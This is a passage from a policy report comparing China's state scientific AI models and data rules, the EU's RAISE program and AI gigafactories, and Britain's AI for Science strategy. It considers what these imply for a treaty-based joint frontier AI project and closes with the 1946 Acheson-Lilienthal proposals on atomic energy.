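The ministry and the NSFC set research priorities and award grants. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state organization with more than a hundred institutes, does much of the research. Its institutes can build models for their own fields. The Institute of Oceanology in Qingdao, for example, released LangYa 2.0 in June 2026, a set of six models for typhoons, extreme rainfall, storm surges, eddies, sea ice and the underwater waves that can damage oil platforms. According to Xinhua's *China releases LangYa 2.0 AI model for full-blown marine phenomenon forecasting* (2026), an international network of sea ice researchers ranked it first among several models for its 2025 forecast of September ice in the Arctic.

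Cities have their own plans. A draft of the Beijing government's *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）* aimed to serve at least 100 organizations by 2027 and to produce at least eight model applications in four or more fields. In December 2025 Chongqing's government issued a plan to carry out AI Plus. Like the State Council, it put science first, and it promised to pass the 70% target for devices and agents in 2026, a year early.

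Companies, state institutes and universities often share staff and projects. Zhang Linfeng, another of the scientists Xinhua interviewed in 2023, was deputy director of a Beijing institute for scientific AI and had also founded DP Technology, which sells scientific AI. The company's staff described their research platform in *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with researchers from the Academy's Institute of Theoretical Physics and from Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing.

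Public computing is just as spread out. In 2024 the science ministry opened the National Supercomputing Internet, an online platform that lets researchers use machines at many centers. The Academy's main scientific AI system has its own combination of supercomputers, AI chips and specialized machines, which Yicai's *磐石·科学基础大模型2.0发布 开启AI赋能基础研究全新范式* (2026) describes as domestic and under Chinese control. China has a strong reason to want such hardware, because the United States has restricted Chinese purchases of advanced chips since 2022.

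Genesis has one official in charge, one platform and one list of challenges, which makes it easy to describe in a treaty. A treaty covering Chinese scientific AI would have to reach dozens of institutes and several ministries, cities and companies, so other members of a joint project would have more places to check. The Chinese government might still find it easier to comply, because the Communist Party appoints the heads of the ministries, the Academy and the cities, and Chinese leaders don't need approval from a separately elected legislature.

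### ScienceOne

The Academy's main system is ScienceOne, or Panshi ("solid rock") in Chinese. The Institute of Automation leads it with help from other institutes. Világgazdaság dates its development to April 2025, and the Academy presented it that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ScienceOne 100, a set of models for individual disciplines, followed on 28 April 2026, and version 2.0 on 17 July.

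The first version relied partly on American models. Its laboratory agent used Google DeepMind's AlphaFold to analyze proteins and Microsoft's MatterGen to answer questions about materials, according to Világgazdaság. Version 2.0 does more of this work itself.

*S1-Omni* (2026), the technical paper on the new model, explains the method. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a possible drug blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells, since blocking it can disturb the heartbeat. The chemist types the question and adds the molecule, written as a line of letters and symbols. A general model with 32 billion parameters converts both into an internal representation, a long list of numbers. It can then write out some reasoning and an answer. It also produces a hidden marker that identifies the type of task and selects a decoder, a separate network that turns the internal representation into the right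 kind of result. For hERG, this is a probability. Other decoders produce the positions of a protein's atoms, the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectrum, or an edited medical image.

ScienceOne is an attempt to combine a chatbot's language ability with AlphaFold's ability to produce good coordinates. Most chatbots give every answer as text, which is a poor way to produce precise quantities or thousands of coordinates, while AlphaFold can't answer questions about the coordinates it produces.

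The developers trained the system in two stages. They first trained the general model to recognize tasks, reason and choose the marker. They then froze it and trained each decoder separately, so that improving one couldn't make another worse. The training data contained more than 8 million records covering over 200 research tasks. The data came from the Academy's scientific corpus and several of its institutes, according to *“磐石”1周年* (赵, 2026), a report in the Academy's newspaper.

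The team trained three versions of the model to test whether written reasoning improves its predictions of six properties of materials. The version trained without reasoning had an average error of 20.5. Training on reasoning organized around crystal structure, composition and symmetry lowered the error to 17.3, while training on loosely organized reasoning raised it to 34.8.

The team also compared the system on 48 properties with two American general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with models made for the field.

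| Properties | Number tested | Better than both general-purpose models | Better than the best specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and other molecules | 25 | 23 | 8 |
| Quantum chemistry | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Materials | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 40 | 8 |

ScienceOne scored 0.87 on the hERG test, one of its eight wins against specialized models. The specialized model scored 0.85 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.56. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen blocker above a randomly chosen harmless molecule, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

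The wins against GPT-5.5 and Gemini are less impressive than they look. In a test of predicting how well molecules dissolve in water, where the true values span about 13 units, GPT-5.5's typical error was 68. At least some of its answers must have been in the wrong unit or wild guesses. A chemist would let a general-purpose model run chemistry software instead of asking it to guess, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would perform in a laboratory.

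Public claims overstated how well ScienceOne performs against specialized models, which are the harder test. 赵 reports that a researcher at the launch said ScienceOne led specialized models in several tasks, including predicting chemical properties. The team's paper shows specialized models ahead on 40 of the 48 properties. In quantum chemistry, ScienceOne's errors on one set of tests were roughly four to ten times as large as the specialized model's. National laboratories that need precise predictions would therefore still want domain-specific models.

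Global Times reported that ScienceOne 100, an earlier version, caught 100% of X-class solar flares, the strongest kind, but did not give its false alarm rate. Without that rate, the result is hard to judge, because a program that predicted a flare every day would also catch them all.

More than 50 of the Academy's institutes use ScienceOne, along with over 30 universities, research bodies and state-owned companies outside the Academy, according to 赵. Its literature tool has written nearly 40,000 reviews, and the team says about 90% of its attributions to sources are correct. The National Astronomical Observatories use a ScienceOne agent with the Guo Shoujing Telescope, which records the spectra of stars and galaxies. At the University of Science and Technology of China, the model directs a robotic chemistry laboratory that made and tested 462 samples. Eight of its 20 best candidates performed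 better than the previous best material. These figures come from the team, though outsiders could at least check the number of samples synthesized.

According to *S1-VL* (2026), the Academy's researchers built the general model inside ScienceOne on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Academy therefore depends on a company for general-purpose AI, as the American laboratories do, but it holds its own copy of the weights.

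### The Intern models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that opened in 2020, develops another general scientific model. The first version, Intern-S1, came out in July 2025, during the same conference as ScienceOne. It combines a language model with 235 billion parameters, again from Alibaba's Qwen series, with a 6-billion-parameter component for images. The laboratory trained it further on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific material, according to *Intern-S1* (2025).

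These numbers can be roughly compared with the compute limits in the proposals for a joint project. Training takes about six FLOP for each token and each parameter in use, and this Qwen model uses about 22 billion of its parameters at a time. The scientific material alone would therefore have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a third of the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 and about one three-thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. The total for Intern-S1 was higher, since Alibaba had already trained the underlying model and the laboratory also used other data. Even so, a treaty would probably allow work like this under the higher limit but not under the lower one.

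The laboratory then built a much larger model, which *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes as "trillion scale". The laboratory's current model, from August 2026, has 397 billion parameters, and the laboratory calls it a preview. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes several changes in how the model learns.

Scientific papers put much of their information in figures, tables and equations, which are lost when software extracts the text, so the model also learns from images of whole pages. It is given the first part of a page and predicts the next piece of the image. For another set of documents, in the life sciences, chemistry and materials science, the researchers measured how much easier a page's text was to predict when the model was also given the figures. They kept only the pages where the figures helped enough, which removed advertisements and decoration.

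The model can also read series of measurements with up to 300,000 time steps, such as a recording of brain activity. A separate part of the network predicts how a series will continue and outputs the prediction directly as numbers, for much the same reason that ScienceOne has decoders.

The laboratory then trained the model to use tools and to write and run code over long tasks, by rewarding successful attempts. This stage takes a lot of computation because the model has to write out every attempt. A small second model made it about 1.7 times as fast by predicting the next four tokens, which the large model then checked together. Such savings matter more to a laboratory that can't freely buy the best American chips.

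The most interesting idea for a joint project is an optional addition called Memory Decoder. Someone who wants to add biology to a model would normally fine-tune it, which can damage its other abilities. Memory Decoder leaves the large model as it is and trains a separate small one, with 4 billion parameters, on the biological data. Both models then predict each next token, and a third, very small network decides how much to trust the small one. If λ is that weight, the final probability of a token is

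p = (1 − λ) × p(large model) + λ × p(small model)

If the large model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the small one gives it 0.8, and the small model's weight λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.35. On a set of biology tasks, adding the small model raised the average score from 56.92 to 60.32.

That is a modest gain, but the method would let a country train a small model on its own data at home and connect it to a large model shared with other countries, without changing the shared model or sending the data abroad. A small model of this size would also be far below any compute threshold yet proposed. But the third network takes the large model's internal representations as input, so a member state would need a copy of the weights or unusually deep access to the joint project's servers.

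The laboratory reports competitive or leading scores for Intern-S2 on several scientific tests. In October 2026 it also claimed that a team had used the model to prove the three-dimensional case of the Ghys conjecture, a problem about chaotic systems that had been open for about 30 years. Xu Disheng, a professor at Greater Bay University and a visitor at the laboratory, led the team. The mathematicians chose the direction, and the model searched the literature, tried many lines of proof and checked steps. Two groups at Peking University formally verified the proof, according to Global Times' *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem*. It is hard to tell from the laboratory's account how much of the proof depended on the model.

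The two state programs compare their models with each other's. In April 2026 the ScienceOne team tested an early stage of its 32-billion-parameter model against Intern-S1 on eight sets of scientific questions. ScienceOne's model, the smaller of the two, scored higher on three sets and lower on five. Under a single national mission, officials would probably have questioned paying for both. But the overlap gives researchers a choice and keeps either institute from becoming the only supplier.

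### What the data rules keep at home

Three sets of rules restrict what a foreign partner, or an international project, could obtain.

In 2018, the State Council's office issued measures on government-funded scientific data. They make openness the norm, with exceptions for state secrets, national security, trade secrets and privacy. Researchers who want to publish in a foreign journal that asks for their data must first give the data to their own institution. An institute may give secret data to a foreign partner only with approval from the department above it and a confidentiality agreement.

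China is stricter about human genetic material. Under a regulation in force since July 2019, foreign organizations and the Chinese organizations they control may not collect or store Chinese genetic samples or send them abroad. They may study the samples with a Chinese partner, usually after official approval. A Chinese partner that wants to pass genetic data to a foreign organization must report the transfer to the authorities and give them a copy of the data. If the transfer could affect public health or national security, it also needs a security review.

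The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to all data and ranks them by the harm a leak could do. Organizations need a government security assessment before they export "important data", which regulators define field by field. In 2024 the internet regulator relaxed the export procedure for data from academic cooperation that contain neither personal information nor important data. The relaxed procedure should cover much of the data in physics and astronomy, but not medical records.

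A Shanghai hospital and a foreign university that wanted to train a model on the genomes of Chinese cancer patients would need approval for the study. Sending the genomes abroad would also require a report, a copy for the authorities and possibly two security reviews, so it would be simpler to train the model in China. The partners would then have to decide whether they could export its weights, which is a harder question because the rules refer to data and don't mention models.

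A joint project would have the same difficulty using data from China as from the American weapons laboratories, although the Chinese restrictions cover more civilian science. The project would probably have to train on Chinese data inside China or do without it.

For example, the Academy's team published ScienceOne's weights and code under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows anyone to use and change them, even commercially. It published only about 10,000 of the more than 8 million training records, so others can run the model but cannot easily train its successor.

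### Open weights and the Shanghai organization

Chinese officials present openness as a principle. Zeng Dajun, who leads the ScienceOne team, told Global Times that China's open models help people around the world in daily life and research. Zhu Yue, a law scholar at Tongji University, described the approach as achieving technological self-reliance through cooperation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology introduced its translation of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) by noting the value the policy places on open-source AI.

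Openness serves Chinese interests as well. Foreign users who build on a Chinese model find its mistakes, write software for it and get used to it. An open model is also a way to compete with American companies that have more chips and keep their best models closed. Universities that can't pay for those closed models still benefit, but because the policy depends partly on these interests, it could change if China took the lead.

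The openness also has gaps. When the Academy presented ScienceOne 100 in April 2026, Global Times wrote that researchers around the world could share it, while Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that the terms for outside researchers were still undisclosed. Since the July release, anyone can download the model's weights, but this does not in itself give access to the platform around the model, which includes more than 8,000 research tools.

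China's most ambitious international AI initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Ten of the founders are African and twelve Asian, according to the news site Arab48. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela also signed. Apart from China, none of the founders named in the press has a company at the frontier of AI.

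The agreement tasks WAICO with promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The official summary doesn't mention training models together, pooling chips or limiting what members may build at home, so WAICO is a forum, not a joint frontier project, and doesn't require China to give up any of its programs. The clearest practical offer was President Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars for developing countries.

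Xi called WAICO an answer to the wishes of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also compared AI development to a symphony that no country should play solo, and objected to governments stretching national security to cover AI. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) links these remarks to American restrictions on chip exports. That link is persuasive, though China's own data rules also depend on a broad idea of national security.

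China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls WAICO a push to shape the rules outside the United Nations system. The founding agreement, however, commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. Both can be true, since WAICO could respect the charter and still give China more influence than it has at the UN. The United States is dealing with China separately, in a bilateral dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026.

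### Budgets and military laboratories

China's spending on scientific AI is much harder to establish than what it has built. Yicai and Xinhua's *磐石·科学基础大模型2.0持续探索科学智能新范式* (刘 and 樊, 2026) give the number of ScienceOne's training records, tools or outside users but not its cost. The Academy's published annual budget covers the whole organization under broad headings such as basic research and doesn't separate out AI. Even complete figures from the Academy would leave out the ministry's grants, the cities' subsidies and whatever Alibaba spent on the underlying models. Any total comparable to the $754 million in Genesis awards would be an estimate that depends on how much of Qwen's cost is included.

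Even less is known about China's military work. The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs the country's nuclear weapons. Its scientists publish in open journals, so outsiders can learn some of the subjects they study, but not which models the academy runs on its classified computers or what it trains them on. The American government has been more open. Los Alamos, for example, disclosed that it had an OpenAI model on its classified supercomputer.

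Chinese civilian and military researchers have published together openly. *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) has co-authors from several civilian universities and from the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an, which China founded in the 1960s to support its nuclear tests. The collaboration proves little about weapons, because the reliability of AI matters in every science.

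The civilian models could also have military uses. ScienceOne 100 includes a model for aerospace, and Intern-S2 can analyze radar signals, which its developers list alongside astronomy and brain recordings. Since the weights of some of these models are public, military laboratories in China or elsewhere could adapt them on their own networks without leaving a trace.

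## Europe's pooled program: RAISE and the AI factories

The European Union's 27 governments share part of their scientific AI programs, whereas one department runs the Genesis Mission and China's many programs all belong to a single state. On 3 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, launched the pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). RAISE is a "virtual institute" that links existing laboratories through common funding, computing and data, and has no laboratory of its own.

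RAISE is the best existing example of states pooling scientific AI. But the states involved are neighbors that already share a budget, laws and a court, and they have pooled only a small part of their spending.

### Why the Commission wants a European program

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) argues that Europe has fallen behind, with less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity in the EU, compared with 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Until 2017 European researchers published more scientific papers using AI than anyone else, but China and the United States have since overtaken them. Scientists who can't get enough time on public computers often turn to private companies, and the Commission fears that this makes them dependent on foreign models.

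The Commission points out that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which European governments fund, provided the high-quality data that made AlphaFold possible. But the model belongs to Google, and private developers outside the EU build most of the leading AI models in biology.

The Commission's remedy is "technological sovereignty", roughly the idea that Europe should control the technologies it relies on. A European laboratory that rents an American model depends on the company's terms and on US export policy. A joint frontier project might give Europe, like Japan, a vote over frontier models. How attractive that is depends on whether European governments compare the project with their current practice of mostly renting American models or with their goal of having frontier models of their own.

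### The two pillars

The first pillar, "AI in science", helps researchers in other fields use AI. It mainly pays for networks of laboratories that work on one subject. The first two calls for proposals, worth €28 million together, cover subjects such as agriculture and environmental pollution, according to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). Another €33 million is for automated laboratories.

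In the Commission's materials science example, laboratories in a network spanning several countries would store their measurements in a common format and train a scientific foundation model on them. The model would guide a cycle of prediction and automated testing much like the one in Genesis. The Genesis laboratories, however, belong to one government, which can tell them to share.

The second pillar, "science for AI", funds research on AI itself. The Commission wants one group of leading European AI institutes to draw up a five-year research agenda with targets and milestones. The institutes would jointly run research projects and supervise doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Eventually they would work as a distributed "European AI Institute", according to *Apply AI*, the call for proposals on CORDIS, the EU's research website.

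Doctoral networks train students in using AI for science, and the pilot pays for them too.

None of this would pay for a frontier model. The Commission has separately committed €70 million to developing large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. That is about a thirtieth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to cost in 2027.

A joint frontier project with exclusivity would affect the second pillar more than the first. A network on soil pollution could continue as before. AI researchers could still work on theory and run small experiments, but they would need the joint project to find out whether a new training method works at the largest scale.

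### How the money adds up

Official documents give several funding figures for RAISE, some of which overlap. The table uses those in the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025).

| Amount | What it pays for | Relation to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| €107 million | The RAISE pilot in 2026 and 2027 | The pilot's own budget |
| €75 million | Networks of laboratories and doctoral networks | Part of the €107 million |
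| €3 million | Coordination among European researchers | Separate, from the 2025 program |
| €600 million | Computing time on AI gigafactories | Separate, and much larger |
| Over €3 billion a year | All AI research under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund | A target, mostly outside RAISE |

The October strategy gave the pilot's budget as €108 million, so the difference is probably rounding. The €33 million for automated laboratories and the €75 million for networks and training also add up to €108 million, so these two items seem to account for nearly all of the pilot. After the €28 million for the first networks, about €47 million of the €75 million would be left for the AI institutes and the doctoral students.

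The €600 million is the largest sum and the least certain. The European Commission wrote "up to" €600 million in its strategy but left out "up to" a month later. The money will buy time on gigafactories, very large computing centers that nobody has built yet, and the amount depends on who will use their computers. The EU also plans to spend a separate €600 million on the first phase of the three largest gigafactories, an amount that depends on the size of their computers.

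Most EU money for scientific AI reaches researchers through ordinary research grants, which together are much larger than the RAISE pilot. Horizon Europe planned to spend about €700 million on AI in science in 2025 alone, and the Commission hopes to double that by 2028. The 2025 figure is close to what the Department of Energy awarded in the first year of Genesis.

After 2027, RAISE will depend on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to settle. The Commission has promised "significant and dedicated" support for AI in science but has not promised a specific amount for RAISE. It plans to bring member states and companies into RAISE as partners in 2028.

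### What has happened since the launch

The Commission planned to set up an academic advisory board for RAISE by the end of 2025 but opened applications only on 15 June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The deadline was 4 September. The board will have 10 to 15 academics who give independent advice, according to Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts*. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced the board's members yet.

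At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission asked companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE. Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind made the first pledges, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Mistral's partnership with CERN on the Flare physics model is also part of the initiative. The Commission will review the pledges every year. It also opened three websites that collect information and connect researchers.

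Google has pledged to give up to 200 European researchers access to models such as AlphaFold 3 and the weather model WeatherNext, along with $3 million in cloud credits, according to BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*. The credits come to $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled. The Commission will choose the researchers from those RAISE already funds, according to Newsbeast's *Η Google παρέχει σε 200 Ευρωπαίους ερευνητές πρόσβαση στα προηγμένα μοντέλα*. Google's pledge to the US program Genesis in the same month was much larger, at $150 million.

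In *Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support to make Horizon Europe research* (2026), the publisher Frontiers promised to use AI to find gaps in the documentation of 1,000 datasets from Horizon Europe projects, and to pay for 100 early-career researchers to publish their datasets. A 2018 Commission study estimated that badly managed research data cost Europe at least €10.2 billion a year. But the €1.6 million is Frontiers' own valuation of its services, and the offer also introduces researchers to a product it is about to sell.

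RAISE is meant to make European science less dependent on foreign technology companies, but it now relies on two of the largest, Google and Nvidia, for some of its tools. Their contributions are small enough that RAISE could do without them, though researchers who build their work around AlphaFold 3 might find it harder to stop using it.

### Supercomputers, AI factories and gigafactories

RAISE depends on computers from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a separate partnership of the EU and participating countries, including some outside the EU. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

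An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer designed or upgraded for AI, together with staff who help people use it. The staff might adapt a research team's program to run on thousands of chips or test a model for errors. EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. Another 13 "antennas" offer free support to small companies.

These computers are largely public property. EuroHPC buys them, and national computing centers host and run them. For example, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer* (2026) names EuroHPC as the buyer of the machine for the Dutch AI factory. Public and private users in the participating countries can apply for time. Selected research projects that already have EU funding skip a second scientific review and get priority over other requests.

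Gigafactories would work differently, because private groups would own most of them. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) explains that consortia will build and run the facilities at their own expense, and that the EU and national governments will sign contracts to buy some of the computing time. Officials hope that a guaranteed customer will persuade investors to provide the rest of the funding. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and will choose up to seven, in two sizes.

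| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. EuroHPC counts the chips in units of Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip used as a standard of comparison. Jupiter has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

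The EU's total could reach €5 billion, but only €1 billion is available before the next budget. EuroHPC has also extended the original bidding deadline of 12 November 2026. Bidders for large facilities have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bidders for medium ones have until 4 February 2027 so that governments can finish their national budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to begin operating, so scientists may not be able to use RAISE's €600 million of computing time until late 2028.

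Industry sources told the news site Reporter that few firms want to rent computers to train their own models, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The sources also objected that public money would cover 34% of the chips but none of the other costs. EuroHPC JU counts memory, networking, cooling and software as well as chips, so the complaint about equipment is overstated. But the consortia will have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, which are a large part of the total cost.

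If consortia build the gigafactories, some will be large enough to matter to a joint frontier project. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in AI training, so 100,000 of them could in theory perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ in about 116 days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of full speed, so 10²⁷ FLOP would take eight months to a year. Jupiter would need several years to perform as many. A treaty with the limit in Forethought's draft could therefore stop a gigafactory from doing the "large-scale frontier AI training" that EuroHPC wants it for.

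The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already exempts systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Because the exemption depends on purpose, it is hard to apply when researchers start a company to sell their model. The European Commission has promised to study what the exemption means for such companies. An international treaty with an exemption for science would have the same problem with much larger models.

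### How the calls limit outsiders

In CORDIS's call for the AI institutes, the Commission first states the aim of ensuring "Europe's technological sovereignty in AI". The consortium should consist of leading European AI research institutions. Each must have its own legal structure, dedicated facilities and a significant number of teams working on AI, and must demonstrate its excellence by objective criteria. On a plain reading, an American or Chinese university would not qualify.

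The Commission also asks the institutes to invite "additional leading European AI research labs and individual experts" during the first year. It isn't clear whether "European" applies to the experts too, so a scientist in Toronto or Singapore might be able to cooperate in a personal capacity.

The call also limits what the institutes may do with their results. If an institute in Munich invented a cheaper way to train models and wanted to sell it or license it exclusively to an American company, it would have to notify the EU first. The EU could object up to four years after the project ended. The rule doesn't mention non-exclusive licenses or published papers, so outsiders could still use the invention as long as they didn't take sole control of it.

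EuroHPC's rules for gigafactories are stricter about control. Each bid needs a coordinator established in the EU and effectively controlled by EU governments, companies or citizens. To judge control, EuroHPC considers vetoes, board seats and financial dependence as well as who holds most of the shares. The organization that hosts and operates the facility must also be in an EU country. Data from its core operations must stay in the EU, beyond the legal reach of other governments.

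Foreign users can apply for time, but the operator must screen everyone, including customers of an American cloud company that rents part of the facility. If an agreement with a foreign user could threaten European interests or security, a public supervisory body has to approve it first.

EuroHPC is more open to foreign suppliers. Companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and from some other partner countries may join a consortium. American, Japanese and South Korean firms therefore qualify, though they can't lead. EuroHPC allows this because the European market might not be able to provide everything a gigafactory needs. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Bidders should have plans for a European software system within four years of opening, but EuroHPC only encourages them to adopt European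 chips.

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that the chips will remain American. This seriously weakens the sovereignty argument, because the United States could restrict sales of new chips or spare parts. The other rules are still useful, because a foreign government can't easily switch off chips already installed in France or read the data on them. The rules protect Europe's control of existing machines much better than its ability to replace them.

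### What member states still run themselves

National governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU, according to the European Commission. Even if the Commission put all its research money into RAISE, most European science would still depend on national budgets. The Commission can ask governments to align their research plans but can't order them to.

The EU's founding treaties protect this arrangement. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU run its own research programs, but not in a way that prevents member states from running theirs. Even governments that agreed to make many laws together, and to let a common court enforce them, kept the right to do their own research.

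Governments also keep control of much of the computing they pay for. Eighteen of the 27 member states joined the gigafactory purchase, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*. The Netherlands and Belgium are among those that didn't. Each participating government pays toward a facility on its own territory and owes nothing if no consortium there wins. It decides how to use its share of the computing time, according to EuroHPC JU. Governments take no part in choosing the winners.

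A bid for a European project can be largely national. Spain's government, the Catalan government, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, the telecommunications company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing are bidding together for one of the large facilities.

Military work stays almost entirely national. EuroHPC will allow gigafactories to run sensitive simulations, including defense-related research, but doesn't require them to handle classified information. France's Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) operates the Alice Recoque supercomputer, which researchers across Europe will share, but uses separate supercomputers to design French nuclear warheads.

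### Britain's own strategy

Britain left the EU in 2020 and runs its own program. In November 2025, the same month RAISE launched, its government published an AI for Science Strategy with up to £137 million in funding, somewhat more than the whole RAISE pilot. The strategy covers data, computing and people, and its first mission is to speed up drug discovery. It also picks five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technologies. This makes it closer to Genesis, which has a list of challenges, than to RAISE, where scientists compete for grants and networks choose much of their own work.

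Britain also has its own AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips but is much smaller than Jupiter. A single government can decide faster than 27 can, though it has less money for computers. The British government has said it will increase public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

The European Commission lists Britain, the United States, China and Japan among countries whose national programs aim partly at technological sovereignty, national security and political influence. Yet Britain takes part in some of the EU's pooled programs. It pays into Horizon Europe as an associated country, joined EuroHPC's research activities in 2024 and hosts one of the AI factory antennas. RAISE is meant to serve researchers in associated countries too, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Resource for Artificial Intelligence Science in Europe (RAISE)*, so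 a British biologist could benefit from both RAISE and Britain's national program.

That arrangement suits Britain because it can join the European work it finds useful and keep full control of its own missions, computers and data. In exchange, it has accepted limited influence over the pooled program, since only EU members can coordinate or host a gigafactory.

### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

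Officials and researchers use "CERN for AI" to describe very different projects. EURAXESS applies the phrase to RAISE, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used it in February 2025 for the gigafactory plan. In both cases, the phrase means that European scientists would share resources too expensive for any one country, as physicists share CERN's accelerators. Unlike CERN, which has its own site, staff and machines, RAISE pays researchers who keep working for their universities.

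Others who cite CERN, including Hausenloy and colleagues and Abecassis and colleagues, have in mind a laboratory that would build frontier models itself. It would need its own engineers, strict security and a huge amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues also want it to have a kind of worldwide monopoly that CERN has never had.

The difference matters in a negotiation because a government could truthfully say that it already belongs to a "CERN for AI" without having agreed to share any frontier model. Success with RAISE would be good evidence that governments can share grants, data and computing time, but weak evidence that they could agree on who may use a powerful general-purpose model or when to stop training one.

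Seven member states and the Commission launched the frontier laboratory EFAI in December 2026 as a separate organization and left RAISE in place. Even among close neighbors, fewer than half as many countries have so far joined EFAI as joined the gigafactory purchase of computing time. Cost and timing could explain much of the gap, since EFAI is new and more governments may join. Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined EFAI but had stayed out of the gigafactory purchase, so willingness to pool one kind of AI resource doesn't reliably predict willingness to pool another.

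## What states kept national in earlier joint projects

European governments have precedents for pooling one part of a technology and keeping the rest at home. American officials proposed dividing atomic energy this way in 1946, and states later divided particle physics, communications satellites and fusion. The founding documents show what governments meant to share and how they planned to distinguish it from what they kept, and the later record shows how well those divisions worked.

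### Atomic energy: "safe" and "dangerous" work

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity agency. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended an international authority that would own and run every activity that could lead to a bomb.

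*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House of Representatives, explains why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection. The same reactor can make electricity or bomb material, and an inspector can't see what a government intends to do with it. If only the authority could lawfully run such a reactor, any government that ran one would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

The consultants didn't want the authority to run everything, however, because they thought a complete monopoly "would be hard to live under" and might make the plan lose support. To decide what the authority should run, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations": obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making these into weapons. Uranium mines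 counted as dangerous under this test, even though nobody can build a bomb with a mine alone. Enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium and research on atomic explosives were dangerous too.

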